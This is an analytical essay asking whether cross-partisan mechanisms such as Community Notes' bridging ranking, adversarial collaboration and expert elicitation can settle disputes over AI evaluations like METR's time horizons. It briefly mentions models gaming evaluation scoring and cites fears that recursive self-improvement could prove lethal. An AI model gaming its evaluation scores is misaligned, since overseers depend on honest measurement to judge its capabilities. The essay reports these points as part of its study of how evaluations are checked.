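# Can cross-partisan consensus mechanisms settle disputed claims about AI risk?

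## What people dispute about AI evaluations, and what settling a dispute requires

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others give a system real jobs to do, or look for a tendency such as deceiving the user. AI companies evaluate their own models, and outside groups evaluate them too. People also cite the results as evidence about how dangerous AI is, but two readers can accept the same score and draw opposite conclusions from it.

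Part of the trouble is that "the evaluation shows this" can mean at least four different claims:

1. Measurement: this system got this score on this test.
2. Validity: the score reflects a real ability or tendency. Researchers call the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures its construct validity.
3. Extrapolation: the trend in the scores will continue.
4. Risk: some kind of harm has a certain probability.

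An argument from a test score to a danger usually passes through all of them, and each step needs evidence that the one before it doesn't supply. (A person can also believe the risk claim on theoretical grounds and care little about any test.)

### The score: METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a chart of "time horizons" that is probably the most argued-over chart in the field. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

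To estimate a horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it gamed the scoring. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

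p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

An average success rate can obscure large differences between tasks. On the first version of the task suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt.

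METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The figures below all come from the enlarged suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 appears in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
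|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen at the top because the suite had too few hard tasks. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

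ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which METR treats as exactly known. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. It could still be off if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but checking that requires data METR has not released. Still, this is how a dispute over measurement ought to go, because METR published most of its data and an outsider reran the analysis without anyone having to negotiate.

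### What the score means

The more serious criticism is about validity. METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions a newcomer can follow and a result that software can grade, but much paid work is nothing like that. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of early September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios put OpenAI's own central estimate at about 12 minutes.

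That gap is large, but METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. The figure comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI, into METR's hours. Naam also responds to the objections that the index may be the wrong measure and that some tasks may be impossible.

METR largely agrees with this kind of criticism. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks an experienced employee's context. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and reports that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Naam's factor of 33 is about one and a half orders of magnitude, which is within that range. He and METR do disagree about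 how much can be inferred from the chart about AI doing research, though Naam objects mostly to the people who extrapolate it.

The November update addressed part of that question. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

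A different objection concerns the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need for it. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten and look the same size on METR's chart. The choice of scale may account for some of the chart's steep climb while models crossed that 2-to-30-minute range.

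### Whether the trend continues, and what follows for risk

METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2023, METR now estimates a doubling time of 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old task suite, and it concedes that the choice of tasks affects the trend. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. METR sets aside an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. But as METR points out, the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so a good fit so far cannot rule out a later slowdown.

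Forecasts have mostly been too low. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that guess much too conservative. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on its own index, starting in April 2024, so the speed-up is probably not caused by METR's choice of tasks. Neither these results nor more measurements of the same kind can settle Naam's doubt about whether gains on gradable tasks carry over to messy ones.

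Drawing conclusions about risk from an evaluation requires even more inference. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took from it a speed-up of about two times and no visible bottleneck. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that builds better AI, perhaps less than a year away, and that if it came that fast it would be likely to kill everyone. Mowshowitz also allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

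Little of that last inference rests on measurement. It needs a causal account of what self-improving systems would do and whether people could stop them. Outsiders also can't fully check the earlier steps, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had, in METR's words, "multiple plausible interpretations".

### The perplexity dispute

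A second argument began that month, between two AI companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed perplexity on November 22 as a shared metric for comparing developers and informing safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. "Pretraining loss" is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They backed perplexity as the measure, calling it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance,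 as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists Kaplan's examples. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The other two drawbacks are that a lab can shift its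 loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a cap on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Neither company contests the other's loss figures, and both want some way to pace development, but they disagree about validity. Kaplan's examples make a good case against relying on loss alone, but that case depends on the capability index being the better guide to capability, which is also a claim about validity. Others took positions in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate to be one of several metrics, and quoted a METR staff member who doubted that it was exactly right for pacing but preferred it to counting computing power.

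### Where opponents part ways

Better tests would reduce disagreement about AI risk if most of it were about measurements. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), by researchers at Emory University, INSEAD and Chulalongkorn University, investigates what people disagree about. An earlier version of the paper sorted the premises behind people's opinions into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The current version adds a fifth type by separating forecasts from facts about the present. The team used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others went away.

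On existential risk, 40.1% of the roots were causal, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were facts about the present, 11.1% were values, and about 4% were definitions. Facts made up 38.6% of all the guests' premises, but the two sides seldom contradicted each other on them. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable in the long run, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a failure.

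Podcast guests are an unrepresentative sample, and the reasons people give on air may not be why they hold their views. Human coders checked the extracted arguments for only thirty speakers. Even so, the pattern fits the time-horizon debate, where the measurement is fairly sound and people disagree about what it means and what follows from it. Koçak and colleagues expect accumulating evidence to shift disputes about forecasts, and critical tests to narrow disputes about causes. Disputes over definitions and values need translation or negotiation. They also warn that today's disagreements could harden into conflicts of identity.

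### Two divides and three mechanisms

"Cross-partisan" can refer to two divides here. One is between political parties, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States. The other is between the concerned camp, who give AI catastrophe this century a high probability, and the sceptical camp, who give it a low one. A mechanism that works across one divide may fail across the other. A person's view of a chart doesn't determine which camp they are in, because they could accept all of Naam's criticisms and still fear AI, but expect the danger later.

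Three mechanisms might produce judgments that opponents accept. Bridging ranking orders statements by how much approval they get from people who usually disagree. The social network X does this in its Community Notes programme, using a statistical technique called matrix factorization. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand which results would support which side. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI catastrophe with 22 people. Expert elicitation collects probabilities from experts through a structured procedure and pools them into one forecast.

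### Four tests of a mechanism

The first question about any consensus mechanism is whether its verdicts are accurate, since opponents can agree on something false. Researchers can go back and check verdicts on measurements and short-range forecasts. They have no such record for claims about catastrophe this century, so any trust in a mechanism's verdicts on those claims has to rest on its results on easier questions. How much trust those results justify is also open to dispute.

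A mechanism also has to produce verdicts on the claims people dispute. One that gave no verdict whenever the camps disagreed would be nearly useless for settling disputes, even if every verdict it did give was correct.

Results can also become outdated before a study is finished. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest models at the end of a six-month study will have horizons about three times as long as those of the models it tested. This is a bigger problem for claims about the best current model than for causal questions, such as whether skill at gradable tasks carries over to research.

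The hardest test of a settlement may be whether the losing side accepts the result. Politeness about the procedure is weak evidence of acceptance. A better sign is that people on the losing side change their stated probabilities, or at least stop making the claim that lost. Anyone who doesn't want to accept the result can easily concede the measurement but argue that the evaluation isn't valid. To prevent this, the two sides have to agree on what the evaluation measures before they see the score.

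## How bridging ranking computes agreement across camps

If people voted on whether METR's chart is misleading, the result would depend heavily on which camp turned out more voters. Bridging ranking tries to remove that effect. Community Notes, its largest working example, lets users of X add corrections and context to posts they think are misleading. X says that its staff cannot edit the notes and that anyone can download the algorithm and its data. Meta's system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads began with the same code, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

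### From ratings to a note intercept

Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. To join, a person must have been active on X for at least six months, verified a phone number and kept a clean record (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes*, 2026). New contributors can only rate notes. They earn the right to write them by giving ratings that match the system's eventual verdicts, and lose it if at least three of their last five notes are labelled unhelpful (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, *Auditing the Auditors*, 2026). Since July 2025, outside developers have also been able to submit notes written by AI, but people still do the rating.

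A rater says whether a note is helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the system records 1, 0.5 or 0. That produces a huge table of raters and notes, nearly all of it blank, since each person rates only a tiny share of the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's first name, introduced the model that X fits to this table. In the notation used here, it predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

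r = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u·g_n

- μ is the baseline, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- h_u is the rater's leniency. Some people approve of nearly everything.
- i_n is the note intercept, the note's helpfulness after the other terms have explained what they can.
- f_u and g_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both sit on the same side of zero and negative when they sit on opposite sides.

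This is matrix factorization, a standard technique in recommender systems. A recommender uses the last term to find things that suit a person's tastes, while Community Notes estimates that term in order to exclude it and use i_n.

The program treats a viewpoint as whatever best explains the differences in how people vote, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out. It isn't given labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. In an example on Meta's *Community Notes* page, Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes on football videos helpful and Maria rates all five unhelpful, so Maria probably sees football differently. If all three later rate a new note helpful, Maria's vote is the most informative because she disagreed with the other two before.

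The program estimates all the numbers together. It looks for the values that minimise

Σ(r_un − r̂_un)² + λ_i(μ² + Σh_u² + Σi_n²) + λ_f(Σf_u² + Σg_n²)

where r_un is the actual rating and r̂_un the predicted one. The first sum is ordinary least squares. The rest, called regularisation, is a penalty on large values, which stops the model from reading too much into a handful of ratings. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i to 0.15 and λ_f to 0.03, so an intercept costs five times as much as a viewpoint factor of the same size.

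That imbalance accounts for much of the bridging effect. Suppose only raters with a viewpoint of +1 have rated a note, and their ratings average 0.65 above the baseline. Any split of the 0.65 between the intercept and the viewpoint term would fit the ratings equally well. The split with the lowest penalty gives the intercept about 0.11 and the viewpoint term about 0.54. A note can only get a high intercept through approval that viewpoint doesn't explain, which in practice means approval from both sides.

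Wojcik and colleagues fitted the model twice. After the first run, they dropped raters whose early ratings had matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts, along with people whose own notes had scored poorly. In the pilot, this removed about half of the raters. After the second run, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 counted as helpful and one at −0.08 or below as unhelpful. Notes in between needed more ratings. They set the threshold for helpful notes high because they thought publishing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

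The model gave each rater and note a single viewpoint number because a second one barely improved predictions on the pilot's roughly 124,000 ratings. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and identified the main axis as left-right politics, but they also found a second axis that one number misses. When they checked an earlier one-axis fit against X's decisions, a note X had published had a higher intercept than one it had rejected in 99.3% of pairs.

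### A worked example

This example leaves out the penalties for now. The baseline μ is 0.3, every rater has average leniency (h_u = 0), and every rater's viewpoint is exactly +1 or −1.

Note A has 100 ratings. The 90 raters at +1 give it an average of 0.95, and the 10 at −1 give it an average of 0.05. The model has to satisfy

0.3 + i + g = 0.95

0.3 + i − g = 0.05

Adding the equations gives i = 0.20, and subtracting them gives g = 0.45. Raters on each side give Note B an average of 0.75, so its viewpoint factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

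On a plain average A wins, by 0.86 to 0.75. On the intercept B wins, and only B passes 0.40.

The sizes of the two sides, 90 and 10, don't affect the result. In this set-up the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus the baseline, so another thousand supporters at +1 would not help Note A. But the ten people on the smaller side together have as much influence as the ninety on the larger one, and an average over ten people is noisy.

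Requiring a high midpoint is also weaker than requiring both sides to approve. A hypothetical Note C that averaged 1.0 on one side and 0.45 on the other would have an intercept of 0.425 and pass, even though the second side's average is below "somewhat helpful".

### The rule X uses now

X has since added conditions that catch some cases like Note C. One requires the note's own viewpoint factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With raters at +1 and −1, Note C's factor is 0.275, so it meets this condition. If the same ratings came from milder partisans at +0.5 and −0.5, the factor would be 0.55 and X would not show the note.

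The penalties matter too. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that under the current scaling the intercept penalty works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If k is the number of real ratings and r̄ is the average amount left over once the other terms have done their explaining, then

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

For Note B, r̄ is 0.45. With 100 ratings split evenly between the sides, its intercept shrinks to about 0.41 and the note still passes. With 71 ratings and the same level of approval, it would narrowly fail. Whether a note passes therefore depends on how many people have rated it as well as how much they liked it.

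As Laprevotte also describes, a "helpful" rating can therefore count against a note. Suppose the model predicts that a lenient rater will give a note 0.7. A rating of 1 is only 0.3 above that prediction, less than the 0.40 the note has to average, so it lowers a borderline note's score. This is somewhat reasonable, because praise from a lenient rater is weak evidence, but it makes the rule harder to explain to someone whose note has disappeared.

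Besides using the main model, X requires a note's helpful ratings to outnumber its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. X briefly delays showing the note, keeps rescoring it for two weeks, and then locks its status. Extra scoring models cover particular topics, groups of raters and newer parts of the programme. Since late 2025, a "Gaussian scorer" has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has scored them. All of these models represent a viewpoint with one number, according to Andreou and Sirivianos.

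X also accounts for raters choosing what to rate. They mostly see notes on posts in their own feeds, and they may already have feelings about the subject. So X sometimes shows a note to randomly chosen users and labels their ratings "population sampled" in the public data. Laprevotte examined these ratings separately as a check. Of those that gave a clear verdict on a published note, 90.8% were "helpful".

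### What the number means

A note intercept of 0.45 is an estimate of how helpful raters find a note, after adjusting for viewpoint and rater leniency. It is not the probability that the note is true, which raters were not asked to estimate.

The intercept's meaning depends on the wording of the question. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, applied the same model to votes on whether people agreed with a statement, so the intercept measured agreement that didn't depend on a person's side. Community Notes asks whether a note is helpful, which also covers tone and clarity. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject a well-sourced note because it sounds combative, and that many may approve of a misleading one because it fits their existing beliefs. In the interview *The Making of Community Notes*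 (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), a member of the programme's team explains that they avoid calling notes fact checks.

To test whether notes persuade people and whether people find them helpful, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users posts that contributors had flagged as potentially misleading, with or without a note. In the first of the two main waves, in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the post. Notes chosen by the pilot's original rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful, cut agreement by 22%. The model's notes also scored higher on helpfulness than notes chosen by the simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans.

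That comparison probably overstates the model's performance. It used 38 notes from the same wave the team used to choose among its candidate algorithms. When the team tested the chosen algorithm on 46 new notes in April 2022, agreement with the posts fell by 26%. The bar for including a note was lower that time, so weaker notes may explain some of the drop. The effect didn't differ significantly between the parties, although nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful and only about half of Republicans did. A persuasive false note might also sway both parties, so researchers have to check the published notes themselves to learn whether they are accurate.

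### When agreement between opponents is evidence of truth

Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, argues that people who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. Simple algebra shows why this could work. Suppose a note deserves a rating of q. Raters on one side add a bias b because the note suits them, and raters on the other side subtract the same b. Both sides also make some shared error e. The two sides' average ratings are then q + e + b and q + e − b. The midpoint is q + e, so the opposed biases cancel but all of the shared error remains.

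When both camps approve of a note, most of the evidence that it is accurate can come from the camp it embarrasses. Suppose each camp approves of 80% of accurate notes, 70% of inaccurate notes that flatter it, and 10% of inaccurate notes that embarrass it. If the camps judge independently, both approve of an accurate note 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and of an inaccurate note that flatters one camp and embarrasses the other 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1), so joint approval is about nine times as likely for an accurate note. The flattered camp's approval adds little to that factor because it approves of accurate notes and flattering inaccurate ones at nearly the same rate.

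If the last assumption changes so that the embarrassed camp also approves of only 10% of the accurate notes, because it rejects anything that hurts it, then joint approval is almost no evidence of accuracy. An accurate note is barely more likely to get it than an inaccurate one, and most accurate notes go unpublished. One side is simply right in this case, but the model cannot detect this from the ratings. Note A would have the same ratings and the same intercept of 0.20 whether it was propaganda that ten people saw through or a plain fact that ten people refused to accept.

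Baxter answers that a note opponents can't agree on may be unable to change anyone's mind, so the site loses little by leaving it out. That is a reasonable position for a social network that wants to inform its readers, but less satisfying for anyone who wants to know which side is right. The interviewer had noticed that the most polarised notes tended to make general claims, such as that the 2020 election was fair, while the successful ones corrected a particular statistic or identified an old photograph. Baxter gave a similar example, a note pointing out that a video of a bombing was two years old.

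Shared ignorance is harder to spot because it looks like consensus. If neither side knows much about a subject, both may approve of a note that sounds well informed. Experiments with politically mixed crowds give some idea of where this happens. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) had small, politically balanced groups of online workers rate the accuracy of headlines, and the ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. Wojcik and colleagues, who review this literature, also cite findings that workers on the left and right agree about which news sources are good, even after learning that their ratings might affect what people see in their feeds.

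Results are more mixed when judging a claim requires outside evidence. Some research in that review found that well-informed crowds did worse than professional fact-checkers even with the help of algorithms, while other work found that a large enough panel beat three expert journalists. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study by Bhuiyan and colleagues (2020) in which crowds' credibility ratings tracked the views of journalism experts more closely than those of science experts. Shared ignorance would produce this pattern, since balancing a crowd politically adds no knowledge of science.

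These experiments support the general idea more than they support the formula. In the headline experiment, deliberately balanced groups judged accuracy directly. Community Notes contributors rate helpfulness instead, and they choose which notes to rate. Some research suggests that they prefer to rate notes written from the opposing side.

The argument also holds only if the two camps judge independently, and X gives raters a reason to conform. Since September 2022, a contributor's standing has depended partly on whether their ratings match the final verdict. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this treats consensus as a stand-in for truth and pushes the minority towards the majority. They followed 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the change, and found that the correlation between how closely a note matched a rater's viewpoint and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

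Alimohammadi and colleagues read this decline as conformity, partly because raters in the smaller camp moved towards the centre. It could also mean that people were thinking harder about quality. The notes being rated may have changed too, because X opened them to all its American users in October 2022, right at the study's cutoff, and to the rest of the world that December. If the conformity reading is right, some of what now looks like agreement between opponents is one side guessing what the other will say, which would carry little information about accuracy.

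### Multiplying, or taking the lower score

The midpoint is only one way to combine two camps' views. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, has people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. It sorts the participants into groups with similar voting patterns and then calculates a "group-informed consensus" for each statement. If A_g members of group g agreed with a statement out of the S_g who voted on it, the group's estimated probability of agreeing is

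P_g = (A_g + 1) / (S_g + 2)

and the statement's score is the product over all the groups, P_1 × P_2 × … × P_k. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when few members have voted. Because Polis multiplies, a statement that one group firmly rejects scores close to zero however much the others like it.

Polis therefore has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Wojcik and colleagues consider it an advantage that their model works along a continuous line and doesn't need this step. The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with 80% agreement in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four, so scores from different consultations aren't directly comparable.

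Another approach replaces human raters with a language model. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of thousands of volunteers on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. One of the five rankings they tried, Diverse Approval, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post qualified if both predictions were at least 3, and its score was the lower of the two.

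The table applies all these rules to the three notes from the worked example. It treats each side's average as a share of approval, splits Note C's raters evenly, and leaves out the penalties and Polis's added constants.

| Note | Averages on the two sides | Plain average | Note intercept | Polis product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
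| B | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| C | 1.00 and 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

All three bridging rules put B first and A last, but they differ on C. The intercept puts C close to B and above the threshold, while the other two rules put it well behind. Diverse Approval requires a score of 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale, so it would reject C, whose 0.45 is below the midpoint of its own scale. Taking the lower of the two camps' scores is the strictest reading of "both sides approve", and it gives the less enthusiastic camp a veto.

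A language model can score a new post without waiting for dozens of people to rate it. But the score only predicts what the camps would think, and Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate those predictions. Across all five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect of Diverse Approval alone was not statistically significant, and the experiment found no effect on people's knowledge of the news. Predicted approval may be good enough for choosing what goes in a feed, but it is a poor basis for settling a dispute because the losing camp can object that its members weren't asked.

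## What deployed crowd fact-checking shows

Community Notes data is public, so researchers can check how bridging ranking has worked since the program began in January 2021. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) counts over 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people up to December 2025.

### Are the published notes accurate?

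The most direct evidence comes from notes about COVID-19 vaccines, a subject on which Americans disagree bitterly. Matthew Allen and colleagues examined such notes in *JAMA* in 2024 and judged 97% of them entirely accurate, as X's own team reports (Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). That fits Jay Baxter's argument that opponents tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. But notes about vaccines can be checked against a large body of settled research, which many disputed subjects lack. The result also can't show how many accurate notes failed to win agreement.

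Broader comparisons show similar results. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2025) reviews a study by Saeed et al. (2022) in which contributors' judgments of posts closely matched those of experts. It also cites Pilarski et al. (2024), who compared notes with the fact-checks that ordinary users post as replies. The two rarely addressed the same post, but usually agreed when they did.

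Some of this accuracy may come from professional fact-checkers. *Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) summarises research which found that at least 5% of English-language notes link to a professional fact-checker, and that the share is 7% among published notes. It also cites a report by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, which found that 8.3% of all proposed notes were published, compared with 12% of those that cited a professional fact-check.

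These figures suggest that direct reliance is small. They probably understate total reliance, since a volunteer can read a fact-check and then link to its source instead. The higher success rate is also hard to interpret, because raters may trust fact-checkers, or fact-checkers may choose claims that evidence can settle.

This dependence matters because crowd systems are replacing some of the fact-checking organisations they rely on. Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations in 2024. When it announced in January 2025 that it would end its American partnerships, 30% of the organisations in an industry survey expected to publish less and 8% thought they might close. Volunteers are also scarce in some places. Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 and found that the programme had caught on in some languages but not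 in others.

### What a note does to a post

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X published a note on 6,753 of them. For each of these, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes were never published. They chose the weights so that the mix gathered reposts, likes, replies and views at the same pace as the real post until its note appeared. They then estimated the note's effect from the difference between the two after that point. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour.

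| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The second column is much lower because notes arrive late. Dividing 11.4 by 45.7 gives about a quarter, so roughly three quarters of the reposts these posts would ever have received happened before the note appeared.

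Estimates of the average delay range from 15 to 26 hours. By 15 hours, a post has typically reached 80% of its audience, according to research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that notes attached within 12 hours reduce reposts by about 50%, while notes attached after about 48 hours reduce them by less than 10%.

X has tried to reach people who saw a post before it received a note. Elon Musk, who owns X, said in July 2026 that it would send users direct messages about posts that get one (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). A message might correct a reader's belief, but it can't undo reposts that have already been made. Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, pointed out that the feature appeared to replicate something X already did, so the change may be smaller than it sounds.

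Fewer reposts also don't mean that anyone has conceded the point. The closest thing to a concession in this data is an author deleting the post. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found that a note roughly doubled the odds of deletion, but an author may delete a post out of embarrassment and still believe it. In another study that Mohammadi and colleagues review, anger in the replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0% after a note appeared, with larger effects on political posts.

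### Most notes never get a verdict

By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes. X was showing 7.9% of them and had labelled another 4.0% unhelpful, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The remaining 88.1% were labelled "Needs More Ratings". About 13% of posts with at least one proposed note end up with a published one. This share is higher than the share of notes published because several people may write notes on the same post.

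Notes can be labeled "Needs More Ratings" for two different reasons. Some lack raters. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of notes with this label have fewer than ten ratings, effectively the minimum for publication. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) explains that X also holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side. These notes keep the label even if dozens of people have rated them. Recruiting more volunteers would help notes that lack raters but do little for those that one side is determined to reject.

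In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed all 1.9 million notes written by March 2025 and their 135 million ratings. They compared the algorithm's viewpoint factors with independent estimates of people's ideology in 13 countries. As intended, the algorithm had found the main political divide in each country and selected notes with support from both sides. As a result, polarising posts get fewer published notes than other posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found this pattern in notes about the 2024 American, British and French elections and the 2025 German election.

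The low publication rate does harm because many of the missing notes are accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked notes on misinformation about the 2024 American election and found that X never showed 74% of the accurate ones. The group chose which claims to examine, so that percentage may not hold for election notes in general, but the finding still shows that the rule can block many accurate notes.

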